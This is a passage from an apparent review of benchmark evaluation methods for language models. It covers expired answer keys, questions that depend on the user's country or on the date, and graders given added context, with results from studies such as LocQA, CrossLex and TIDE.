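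Outdated answer keys would probably affect the scores of today's models more. The eight models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, only one is commercial, and none is a large or reasoning model. A model that searches the web gives more current answers, so under an old key, more of its correct answers are marked wrong and fewer outdated ones are marked right. A model that always gave the current answer would lose a point on every question whose listed answer has expired, and more have expired since July 2025.

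### Whether regrading changes the ranking

Researchers often care more about which model is better than about a model's exact score. If old keys lowered every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would still be reliable. The table ranks the eight models on the time-sensitive part of Natural Questions.

| Model | Rank by old key | Rank by current answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 1 |
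| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 | 2 |
| Ministral 8B | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 5 |

Regrading reverses the order of 13 of the 28 pairs among the eight models. All four Llama models fall, GPT-4o-mini stays first, and the other three rise. Regrading reverses 11 pairs on BoolQ, 7 on SelfAware, 4 on TruthfulQA and 3 on TriviaQA.

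Part of this may come from how the study found the current answers. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B extracted many of them from search results. When the evidence was unclear, each model may have extracted an answer from its training data instead, which would then match its own response to the question. This can't be the whole explanation, since Ministral also rose and did not extract any answers.

Some of the reversed pairs were also nearly tied under the old key, where Qwen2.5-14B beat Ministral by a single question. The changes are small on the full benchmark. Regrading raises GPT-4o-mini's overall score on Natural Questions by 1.3 points and lowers Llama 3 8B's by 0.4, so two such models would change places only if they had been within about 1.7 points of each other. On TruthfulQA the corresponding margin is 4.5 points, which is enough to affect how close competitors rank.

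Corrections to other benchmarks have had mixed effects on rankings. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of a test in which AI agents turn questions into database queries, and the 16 agents moved by an average of five places. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), correcting 27 answers in a set of 300 tax cases reduced the gap between two models from 14 cases to 4 but didn't change their order. In both studies, the old key had helped some systems more than others. However, the corrected answers had been wrong from the start, so these results don't show the effect of answers going out of date.

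Ageing may affect comparisons between systems less when they all ran at the same time. *EverydayBench* (2026) tests agents on 77 everyday online tasks and checks their claims against live web pages. Its researchers saved the agents' outputs and judged them again 20 and 30 days later. Scores changed as prices and availability changed, but comparisons between agents stayed largely the same. However, a month is a short time, and the agents had all used roughly the same version of the web. Language models with different knowledge cutoffs are trained on data from different periods, so an expired key can favour the older model.

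### When the documents change but the answers don't

Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Fresh?*, found that FreshStack, a benchmark for retrieval models, ranked the models almost the same way a year later. Retrieval models search a collection for documents relevant to a question. The researchers used 203 questions that programmers had asked about LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models.

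They collected documentation and code from ten related projects in October 2024 and again in October 2025, as each stood at the time. LangChain's own part shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628 in that year. They then used a language model to identify which documents in each version supported the 640 key facts needed to answer the questions. The 2025 collection still supported all but one of those facts.

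Kuissi and colleagues compared the rankings of 14 retrieval models using Kendall's τ. If $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings and $R$ the number in reverse order, then, when there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - R}{C + R}$$

A τ of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. The τ was 0.978 for the share of relevant documents that a model found in its top 50, which means only one of the 91 pairs of models changed places. It was 0.846 (7 reversed pairs) for a measure that also rewards variety, and 0.692 (14 reversed pairs) for how many of the key facts the top 20 documents covered. By the same formula, the two rankings on Natural Questions have a τ of only (15 − 13)/28 = 0.07.

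The two studies changed different things. Kuissi and colleagues updated the documents and reassessed which ones were relevant, but they still took the key facts from the original answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In the notation of *When Benchmarks Age*, they kept the original answers, $y_i$, and didn't look for current answers, $y_i^*$, to compare them with.

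A retrieval model is also less likely to favour old answers. It ranks documents mainly by how well they match the question, so moving a piece of code to another project affects most retrieval models similarly. When a language model answers from memory, its answers depend on its knowledge cutoff, so replacing "Beijing" with "Milan" in the answer key raises one model's score and lowers another's.

A key fact may no longer be good advice even if documents still support it. For one question about an import error in LangChain, 91.7% of the supporting documents came from LangChain itself in 2024, but by 2025 the largest share came from LlamaIndex, a competing library. Those documents may support the old fact without helping someone whose current version of LangChain fails.

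Kuissi and colleagues acknowledge that other subjects may behave differently. They note that on Wikipedia the answer to a question may change, and that researchers may need to write new key facts for each date before they compare systems.

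## Legal and civic questions that do not name a country

The answer to "What is the legal drinking age?" is 21 in the United States and 18 in Britain. Neither age has changed in decades, so regrading with current answers doesn't help. Answers to questions about taxes, pensions, healthcare and complaints procedures also differ by country, and a person who follows the wrong country's rules can miss a deadline or lose a benefit. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a report of Canadian accountants correcting AI tax advice that applied American rules.

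### Sixty prompts in English and Chinese

Wang and Suresh tested which country chatbots assume when a prompt doesn't name one. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Complaint mechanisms for public services", and removed the names of countries, laws and agencies. A bilingual researcher produced each prompt in English and Chinese.

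They gave the prompts to four models from American developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered every prompt under three conditions: without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to "Give only one answer". This produced 2,520 responses.

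One bilingual annotator read all the responses without knowing which model wrote each one. A response counted as American if it named the United States or relied on something specific to it, such as the Internal Revenue Service. A response that described both American and Chinese tax brackets counted as covering several countries, and one that explained how income tax works in "most countries" counted as general. A second annotator relabelled 150 responses and agreed on 83% of them.

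The table pools the seven models, using the paper's separate figures for the American and Chinese groups. The numbers are percentages of responses.

| System prompt | Language | United States | China | Another country | Several countries | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| None | Chinese | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| Helpful | English | 25 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 45 |
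| Helpful | Chinese | 1 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 44 |
| One answer only | English | 75 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

Without a system prompt, the models assumed a single country in 40% of responses. The "several countries" column is the closest measure of conditional answers. The study doesn't give a rate for clarification requests because its labels had no category for them. Any reply that only asked which country the user meant must have been counted in one of the last two columns.

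The language of the prompt made a large difference to which country the models answered for. When prompted in Chinese, they answered for China about half the time. When prompted in English, they more often compared countries or stayed general, and when they chose one country, it was usually the United States. All seven models shifted in the same direction under all three conditions, so they weren't simply favouring their developers' home countries. Without a system prompt, the American models answered for China on 43% of the Chinese prompts. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, never assumed China when the prompt was in English.

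The instruction to give only one answer raised the share of single-country responses to 74%, although it gave no information about the user's location. Many benchmark prompts contain a similar instruction, so their results may overstate how often models assume a country in ordinary use.

### Unemployment insurance in two languages

One of the prompts is "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", or 失业保险制度及其覆盖范围 in Chinese. A Chinese engineer who has just lost a job in Berlin might type it into a chatbot. Benefits last up to 24 months in China, normally up to 12 months in Germany for people under 50, and up to 26 weeks in most American states.

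If the models respond to this prompt as they do to the average one, about half of the responses in Chinese will describe China's system, and one in eight will compare countries. In English, about a quarter will describe the American system, and nearly half will compare countries. In either language, the engineer is very unlikely to get an answer about Germany alone. Asking in English is still more useful, because a comparison shows that the rules depend on the country.

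The wording of the prompts may also have contributed to the difference. The Chinese versions use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One asks about 行政复议 ("administrative reconsideration"), a specific procedure in mainland law. The English versions use the American spelling "labor". Wang and Suresh acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of language from the effects of translated wording or hidden instructions from the companies that run the models. They also note that the prompts are much shorter than most real requests for help, which often contain other clues.

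### American answers in other languages

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested 32 models on a wider range of languages. Their dataset, LocQA, has 44 questions in 12 languages, about such things as the retirement age and the emergency phone number, with separate answers for 49 combinations of language and country. To measure how strongly models favour the United States, they took the share of responses in languages other than English that included the American answer, and subtracted the share expected if models favoured no country:

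$$B_{US} = P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{expected}} = 0.50 - 0.26 = 0.24$$

The subtraction is necessary because some American answers are also correct elsewhere. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too, for example.

This result seems to conflict with the audit, where hardly any Chinese prompt got an American answer, partly because the two studies count differently. Mor-Lan and colleagues count any response that includes the American answer, even alongside the local one. Such additions were the most common type of American bias, at 17.5% of responses, while the American answer replaced the local one in only 6.5%. Most of the additions would fall under "several countries" in the audit.

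Models also favoured some countries over others with the same language. In Spanish, answers for Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States came up more often than expected, and answers for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador less often. When asked in Spanish for the national emergency number, one model answered "911", which is right for Mexico but not for Spain, where the number is 112.

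Training models to follow instructions made them list more answers to each question. This reduced favouritism among countries that share a language but increased the bias towards the United States, because the extra answer was often the American one.

### What a key for one country measures

If a benchmark's answer key contains American answers, translating only the questions into Chinese leaves those answers in place. This has happened to MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) classifies the knowledge in MMLU's translated versions as US-centric.

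When the models in the audit had to give one answer, 75% of their English responses and 2% of their Chinese ones applied American rules. Leaving aside general answers and rules that the two countries share, those percentages are the highest scores the models could get against an American key. Against a Chinese key, the limits would be 1% in English and 53% in Chinese. The models could get these scores even if they answered every question correctly for the country they assumed, but a researcher who saw only the scores against the American key might conclude that they know less law in Chinese or understand Chinese poorly.

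The drinking age is 21 in the United States and 18 in Britain. A key that gives only the American age can produce scores as misleading as those from an expired key, but its answer is still true in the United States. Checking it against a current American source will bring up no error, so a regrading like the one in *When Benchmarks Age* can't detect the problem.

Updating an outdated answer key removes the advantage it gives to models with older information, but a key written for one country favours models that assume that country for as long as the benchmark is in use.

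### When the question names the place

A model that knows the user's country can still get the law wrong, and does so more often for some places than for others. For *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 posts from a legal advice forum on Reddit and rewrote them as short scenarios about housing, employment, family, crime and traffic. They removed any sign of location, then put each scenario to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

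The models had to answer the question, cite a specific legal provision and summarise it. Two lawyers looked up each provision and compared it with the summary. They labelled a summary accurate if it was right in all essential respects, a minor hallucination if it was right in most, and a major hallucination otherwise. The hallucination rate is

$$hr = \frac{\text{major} + \text{minor}}{\text{all responses}}$$

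where the total also includes responses that cited no law. There were 300 responses for each city.

| Place | Hallucination rate | Major hallucinations only |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| London | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Sydney | 0.61 | 0.46 |

These rates are based on the model's summary of the law it cited, not on its answer to the user's question. In one example, a model said that a landlord in Los Angeles must return a deposit within 21 days and summarised the rule correctly, but cited the subsection before the right one, which counted as a minor hallucination. In another, a model said that a court in Sydney can hear a case in the absence of a defendant who has fled, and can issue an arrest warrant. The section it cited is about appeals by offenders whose parole has been revoked, so this counted as a major hallucination, whether or not the answer was right. Curran and colleagues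 checked that the answers addressed the questions and that the summaries supported the answers, but not that the answers were correct.

In Sydney, the error rate differed between federal and local laws. The models cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales 32 times, and every summary contained an error. For the Fair Work Act, a federal employment law, the rate was 39%. Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn less about the laws of small jurisdictions because fewer web pages discuss them. If so, asking "Which country?" would help less in Sydney than in Los Angeles. For a tenancy dispute, the model would also need to know the state.

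These were models from late 2024. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CROSSLEX*, tested newer ones on the law of China, California and Germany, and scored answers and citations separately. Their benchmark, CrossLex, has 6,149 questions based on 385 sets of facts. In one set, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract's validity may depend on whether a guardian approves it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel the contract, and in Germany, the contract may need a parent's consent before or after the purchase.

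In the simplest task, the question names one jurisdiction, and the wrong options include the rules of the other two. A model that ignored the jurisdiction would often choose a rule that is correct in another jurisdiction. In the hardest task, the model gets one set of facts and a list of conclusions, and has to match each jurisdiction to its conclusion. The table gives scores in percent. The citation score is an F1 that compares the laws a model cites with those in the answer key.

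| Model | One named jurisdiction | Citations in that task | Matching all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 60.0 | 43.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 60.6 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 46.1 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 60.6 | 71.8 |

The models almost always chose the right conclusion when they knew the jurisdiction, even when their citations were poor. The rates in *Place Matters* therefore probably overstate how many answers were wrong. However, CrossLex is easier in some ways, since the models only had to recognise the right option. Yang and colleagues also kept a question only if three other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed on its answer, which removed many questions that similar models would get wrong.

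They interpret the low matching scores as a failure to keep legal systems apart. GPT-5.6's detailed scores suggest another explanation.

GPT-5.6 matched all three jurisdictions on 43.7% of the questions and each one separately on only 47% to 51%, so it usually got either everything right or almost everything wrong. Swapping two jurisdictions would have left the third one right, so this pattern looks more like trouble with the task format than confusion about German law.

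For INCLUDE-2.0, Romanou and colleagues collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries, mostly from school, professional and licensing exams. They used GPT-5.5 to label each question by how its answer depends on place. They call a question region-conditional if its correct answer can differ between regions, as with voting ages, speed limits and civil procedure. A region-agnostic question, such as one in mathematics, has the same answer everywhere. The table gives accuracy in percent for the original questions and for English translations.

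| Model | Region-agnostic, original | Region-agnostic, English | Region-conditional, original | Region-conditional, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 77.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 75.9 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 | 73.2 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

The prompt always names the country that the question comes from, so these scores don't measure what a model would assume without it. Even so, translation into English lowered all four models' scores more on region-conditional questions than on region-agnostic ones. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.2 points on region-conditional questions and 1.0 point on region-agnostic ones. The models may still have used the language as a clue to whose rules applied, or they may recall local rules better in the local language. Faulty translations of legal terms could also explain the larger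 drop.

Romanou and colleagues leave region-conditional questions out of their analysis of missing knowledge, because a model that gets one wrong may have applied another country's rules. The labels are imperfect, since GPT-5.5 agreed with human annotators on about 80% of a 100-question sample. The category includes disputed history and politics as well as law, and they warn that a single stored answer for a region can present one authority's view as fact.

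Another way to detect a fixed assumption is to ask the same question about two countries and require a different answer for each. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) contains 1,700 such pairs, built from questions like "Which agency releases census numbers?" A model that always gives the American answer fails every pair, because it is right for at most one of the two countries.

### Assuming a country or asking for one

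People usually ask about the place where they live, and a chatbot that asked "Which country?" every time would be tiresome. Under OpenAI's published rules, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), a model should weigh how bad a wrong assumption would be against the burden of asking. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear, the model should normally attempt an answer and mention what further information would help.

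This can be written as a simple rule. If $p$ is the probability that the assumed country is right, $L$ is the harm from an answer for the wrong country, and $c$ is the cost of asking, then assuming is better when

$$(1-p)L < c$$

The value of $p$ depends on the evidence. A question in Japanese is good evidence that the user means Japan. A question in French is weaker evidence of a particular country, because French is an official language in 29 countries, and a question in English is weaker still. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models did better on cultural questions when an English prompt named the culture than when the local language was the only clue.

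Immigrants, international students and others who may not know the local rules are the people most likely to write in a language that doesn't match their country. Guessing the country from the language therefore tends to fail the users least able to notice the mistake. A device's location would be better evidence for the engineer in Berlin, but it would be misleading if the question were about a pension in China. Without such evidence, a model's default may just reflect its training data, as it did for SituatedQA's 2021 model, which did much better on American answers than on Indian ones.

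The case for asking is strongest in law, where $L$ is often high and users may not realise they have left something out. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that legal benchmarks use facts that experts have selected and organised, while people without lawyers often omit facts that matter. About three quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one person without a lawyer. A lawyer would ask such a person where the dispute took place before explaining the rules.

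Clarifying questions also have drawbacks. Wang and Suresh note that repeated questions can burden newcomers who don't yet know the official terms. For an emergency number, even one question wastes time, so a short conditional answer such as "112 in Spain, 911 in Mexico" would be better. Conditional answers are less practical for income tax, where a useful answer for one country may take several paragraphs.

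Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot start its response by either asking for the location or stating which country its answer covers. Opening with "In China, …" would immediately show the engineer in Berlin that the answer doesn't apply, and a user in Shanghai would have only a couple of extra words to read.

Stating an assumption doesn't help much if the assumption is wrong and the user needs the whole answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studied AI agents that write research reports and found that the agents usually failed to notice when a request lacked key information. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. In three of the four conditions, these reports lost more quality than those where the agent had noticed nothing, probably because agents notice the most serious gaps, where a guess is least likely to be right.

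## Giving the grader the missing date or context

Whether "21" is a good answer to "What is the legal drinking age?" depends on the user's country. A grader who doesn't know the country has to assume one, just as the model did. Several research groups have therefore given the grader the missing context. Some invent details about the user, while others fix the date on which a claim has to be true or grade the date in an answer separately from the fact.

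### Inventing a user for the question

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024; final journal version 2025) started with 3,580 queries from five datasets used to compare chatbots. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of them needed more context. For each of these, a model wrote up to ten follow-up questions with possible answers, and GPT-4o chose one answer to each question so that the answers together described a consistent user.

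One of the study's examples is "Is coffee good for you?", with the follow-up question "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes". Suppose a judge compares two responses. Response A is an attractive list of benefits, such as antioxidants and mental alertness. Response B is plainer but warns that caffeine can raise blood pressure. The table shows how the study's three conditions would apply to this query.

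| Who gets the context | Effect on the coffee query |
|---|---|
| Nobody | The judge may well prefer A because it is better presented |
| The judge only | The responses are the same, but B now suits the user better |
| The judge and the models | Both models can write about blood pressure, and the judge compares the new responses |

Malaviya and colleagues tested three pairs of models from 2024. Either three people or five LLM judges compared each pair of responses and picked a winner or declared a tie. The table gives their agreement, the average percentage of judges who sided with the majority.

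| Models compared | Judges | No context | Judge only | Judge and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 70.7 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | LLMs | 68.0 | 78.3 | 74.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 66.0 | 71.3 | 74.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | LLMs | 64.0 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 71.3 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
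| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | LLMs | 73.2 | 81.0 | 75.9 |

Context raised agreement by about 3 to 11 points. The increase was statistically significant in all six comparisons for the LLM judges, but in only one of six for people.

The agreement percentages are also less impressive than they look, because random choices would produce high percentages too. If three people each pick one of two responses at random, all three agree a quarter of the time and two agree the rest of the time, so average agreement is 75%. For five people it is 69%. Allowing ties lowers these baselines, to 63% for three people who pick each of the three options equally often. Even so, agreement without context was close to the level expected by chance.

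In the two conditions with context, the instructions also required judges to check each response against the follow-up answers before choosing a winner. Some of the extra agreement may come from this checklist.

Context also changed which model won. When only the judges had it, the LLM judges reversed their preference in all three pairs. GPT-4o, for instance, lost to Gemini 39% to 53% without the context but won 54% to 46% with it. The human judges switched their preferences, to GPT-4o and Gemma, only when the models also had the context.

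Giving the context only to the judge is the better test of grading, because the responses stay the same. When the models also get the context, they write new responses, so a reversal may just mean that one of them is better at using the extra information.

### Which users the default answers suit

Malaviya and colleagues also used the judge-only condition to find out which users GPT-4o's ordinary answers suit. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each answer's relevance to different users on a scale of 1 to 5. The ratings were higher for people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults than for other groups, and higher for people with a basic understanding of the subject than for experts.

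Human ratings of 75 queries partly supported these findings. They correlated with Gemini's ratings at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture but only 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is weak.

The method could give credit to a conditional answer, which exact match never does. Suppose the query is "When was the last time states were created?" and the judge's context places the user in Nigeria. "1959 in the United States, 1996 in Nigeria" contains the date this user needs. "1959" and "1959, in the United States" are both wrong for the user, but the second makes the mismatch obvious. The judge would probably prefer any reasonable answer to a clarification request, because the request satisfies none of the follow-up answers, even though "Which country?" may be one of the follow-up questions.

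However, few queries in the study resemble this one. Models selected the queries under instructions that objective questions with straightforward answers don't need context. The taxonomy of missing details includes the user's location but not the date.

### Labelling claims for a stated date

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) introduced JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese dataset that gives every true-or-false label a date. It tests models that check claims rather than models that answer questions. Niwa and colleagues collected two LLM responses to each of 85 questions about misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media, then split the responses into 1,913 claims.

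Three annotators checked each claim against up to ten web pages from approved sites, such as those of government departments, newspapers and listed companies. They gave the claim one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence shows that the claim was true at the reference time | 48.6% |
| Refuted | The evidence shows that it was false at the reference time | 13.1% |
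| Not enough information | The pages don't settle the matter | 29.2% |
| Unevaluable | Nobody could check it, for example because it is an opinion | 9.1% |

The reference time for a claim is the day Niwa and colleagues collected the evidence, unless the claim contains its own date. For example, the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money is labeled "refuted" as of 15 February 2026, because a source on that date describes the service as currently free.

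The annotators also recorded how important each claim was to the question. "Calling an ambulance is generally free" is a main claim, while a statement about hospital charges is supplementary.

Niwa and colleagues then asked six models to label all the claims except the unevaluable ones. The table shows how the models scored when they received the passage the annotators had relied on. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

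| Model | Claim only | With the date | With the date, question and full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.691 | 0.684 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.695 | 0.666 | 0.352 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.370 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.724 | 0.745 | 0.334 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.770 | 0.776 | 0.714 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.753 | 0.761 | 0.750 |

Giving the grader the date made little difference. The largest change in any test was 0.063, and three of the six models showed no significant change under any condition. The supplied passage already contains the relevant information, which makes the small effect less surprising. The scores also average over all the questions, only 46% of which have answers that can change, so a larger effect on those questions could be hard to see.

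When working from memory, five of the models scored slightly lower if they were given the date. The date doesn't supply newer facts, so a model whose information on a subject ends in 2024 can only guess whether anything had changed by February 2026.

Adding the surrounding question and response had a much larger effect, cutting the scores of the four small open models by about half. LLM-jp-4 labelled 93% of claims "supported", up from 54%. It apparently treated the response as evidence, even though the prompt warned that the response might be wrong.

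All six models were also less accurate on main claims than on supplementary ones, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points. Supplementary claims are about two and a half times as common, so an overall score mostly reflects statements that don't answer the question.

The labelling rule treats dated answers fairly because a claim with its own date has to be true on that date. "As of September 2021, the United Nations had 193 members" should therefore count as supported, although FreshQA's Strict mode rejects it. A conditional answer would split into one claim per country, each of which could be supported separately. A clarification request makes no factual claim, so it would be neither credited nor penalized. These are inferences from the labelling rules, since the benchmark scores the fact-checker and not the model that wrote the response.

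### Why a dated label still gets old

The label on the ambulance claim will always be right for 15 February 2026, but if Japan introduced a charge in 2027, fact-checkers could no longer rely on the label for current answers. Niwa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't produce labels for other dates, and that the labels and evidence will need updating.

Some labels depend on an event not having happened yet. One claim, for example, is that no decision to abolish a gift-tax exemption in 2024 has been announced. The annotators could also mark such claims as supported if none of the pages mentioned the event. An announcement, or a page the search missed, could change the verdict.

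The evidence will also become harder to reproduce. The public dataset contains web addresses and the quoted passages, but not the full pages. A researcher who repeats the full-page tests in a few years may find that some pages have changed or disappeared.

Annotation cost about $7.50 per claim, or $14,632 in all. Updating only the questions whose answers can change would be cheaper, but someone would first have to find out which answers had changed.

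### Scoring the fact and its date

A benchmark can instead put a date in the question and check the date given in the response. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds questions from databases that record when each fact started and stopped being true. One question is which president of Brazil left office exactly four months before 1 May 2019. The correct response names Michel Temer and gives 1 January 2019 as the end of his term.

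Kim and colleagues scored the name and the date separately, then counted how often both were right. On questions about current facts from Wikipedia, eight models gave the right answer 56.9% of the time on average, but gave both the right answer and the right date only 35.2% of the time. The prompt asked for the dates, so the models had not left them out just to be brief.

*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to customs rules in Bangladesh. Its benchmark, TIDE, has 3,050 questions about 644 official documents from 1969 to 2025. A new rule usually names the rule it replaces and the date it takes effect, so the old rule remains the right answer for earlier dates.

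For questions that need a written answer, three LLM judges each fill in the same yes-or-no form. For every date in the stored answer, they record whether the response gives that date. They also record whether the response contradicts any of the dates and whether the rest of it has the right meaning. A program takes the majority verdict on each point and calculates the score.

Let $n$ be the number of dates in the stored answer and $m$ the number that the response gives correctly. Let $\mu$ be 1 if the meaning is right and the response contradicts none of the dates, and 0 otherwise. The score is

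$$S = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } n = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } n = 1 \text{ and } m = 0 \\ 0.5 + 0.5\mu & \text{if } n = 1 \text{ and } m = 1 \\ 0.5\,\dfrac{m}{n} + 0.5\,[m=n]\,\mu & \text{if } n \geq 2 \end{cases}$$

where $[m=n]$ is 1 if every date is right and 0 otherwise.

One question cites a rule of 2 June 2016 that set the duty-free allowance for airline crew at $300, and asks what changed nine years later. The stored answer is that the allowance was cut to $150 on 3 June 2025. Because the interval is in years, a response only has to give the right year. The table applies the formula to several possible responses.

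| Response | Date right | Meaning right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 2025 it was cut to $150" | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| "$300 from 2016, $150 from June 2025" | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| "In 2025 it rose to $400" | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| "$150" | No | Yes | 0 |
| "In 2024 it rose to $400" | No | No | 0 |
| "Which rule do you mean?" | No | No | 0 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash gave an answer like the one in the fifth row, with the change in 2024 and the allowance rising from $300 to $400.

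This scoring credits qualified and conditional answers as long as they contain the right date and fact. The right amount without a year, "$150", scores 0, while a response with the right year and the wrong amount gets half marks, even though the first would be more useful to a crew member packing for a flight. The model's prompt asks for a "direct, factual answer" without mentioning that an undated one may score 0. Kalai and colleagues proposed stated confidence targets because they objected to hidden penalties, and their objection applies here too.

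The formula can also penalise a good summary. Another question asks how the crew allowance changed between 2012 and 2025. The stored answer gives $100 for 2012, $300 for 2016, 2023 and 2024, and $150 for 2025. A response that gave only the starting amount and each change would leave out nothing important. But if the program counts all five years and the judges find only 2012, 2016 and 2025, the score is 0.5 × 3/5 = 0.3.

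### Results for different dates

Sobhani and colleagues had nine models answer questions from memory, with ten retrieved clauses, and with the full documents behind each question. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of fully correct answers for four kinds of question.

| Kind of question | From memory | With retrieved clauses | With the full documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value from a single rule | 30.1–41.8 | 78.2–94.1 | 74.0–88.0 |
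| The rule in force on a certain date | 29.2–46.4 | 47.4–66.7 | 52.2–75.3 |
| The change after an interval, such as nine years | 3.8–12.4 | 18.9–48.0 | 36.4–68.0 |
| A false statement to correct | 1.7–7.9 | 13.9–25.1 | 14.7–27.6 |

The models could usually find a value in one rule. They had more trouble working out which of several rules applied, even with all the necessary documents in the prompt. Without the documents, they also tended to answer as if amounts only increase. When Sobhani and colleagues asked them to put three crew allowances in date order, all nine models chose $100, $150, $300. The correct order is $100, $300, $150, which eight of the nine gave when they had the documents.

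The low scores in the last row, about 21% on average, need a different explanation from Sobhani and colleagues' conclusion that models trust a confident false statement over an official text. On the items they could compare across all three settings, models with the full documents adopted the false value only 16% of the time and gave the official one 66% of the time.

Much of the difference probably comes from the dates. One question is whether a 2017 notification is the legal basis for tax concessions on making LED lamps. The correct answer is no, but the stored answer also includes the notification's purpose, its date, and the dates of later changes. A response of just "No" contains none of those dates and scores 0.

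TIDE's dated answers should stay correct, but the benchmark will lack newer rules, so Sobhani and colleagues plan periodic updates.

### How realistic the added context is

Invented context can make grading easier even if it doesn't resemble what real users need. Malaviya and colleagues asked people to review the follow-up questions for 154 queries, and the reviewers considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. But they checked each question and its possible answers separately from the others, and ten plausible details can together describe an unlikely person.

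In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), people with experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the user profiles. An LLM judge rated the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with low incomes, heavy debts and little support, ratings of the same responses fell from about 5 out of 7 to about 3 when the judge could see the profile.

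Kempermann and colleagues also tested whether users could close this gap by saying more about themselves. They asked regular users of language models which facts they would mention, then added up to five of those facts to the prompt. The rating for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below what a judge without the profile gave. People may not type what they say they would disclose, and no human experts checked the judge's ratings.

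### When the judge is wrong

A judge can also misuse or ignore the context. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), explaining the user's request to LLM judges consistently improved their safety verdicts on one dataset but had no significant effect on another.

Separating the date from the fact gives the judge simpler decisions, but the judge still makes errors. Kim and colleagues checked their judge by hand and found that it had assessed 91.1% of the dates correctly. If three such judges made independent errors, their majority verdict would be wrong only about 2.2% of the time. But language models often make the same mistakes, so the real benefit is likely to be smaller. TIDE's three judges agreed closely, but that doesn't show they were right. The human raters in Sadi and colleagues' study also agreed closely, and they had all been marking clarification requests as wrong.

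Two specialists who reviewed the TIDE judges' decisions gave them an average score of 94 out of 100. This is good evidence that the judges followed the rules, but it doesn't show that a correct amount without a date should score 0.

### What the model no longer has to notice

A model given the date or country doesn't have to realise that it matters, as in RealTime QA and RT-QA. JSFactCheckBench puts the reference time at the top of the prompt, and most of TIDE's questions contain a date or a numbered rule.

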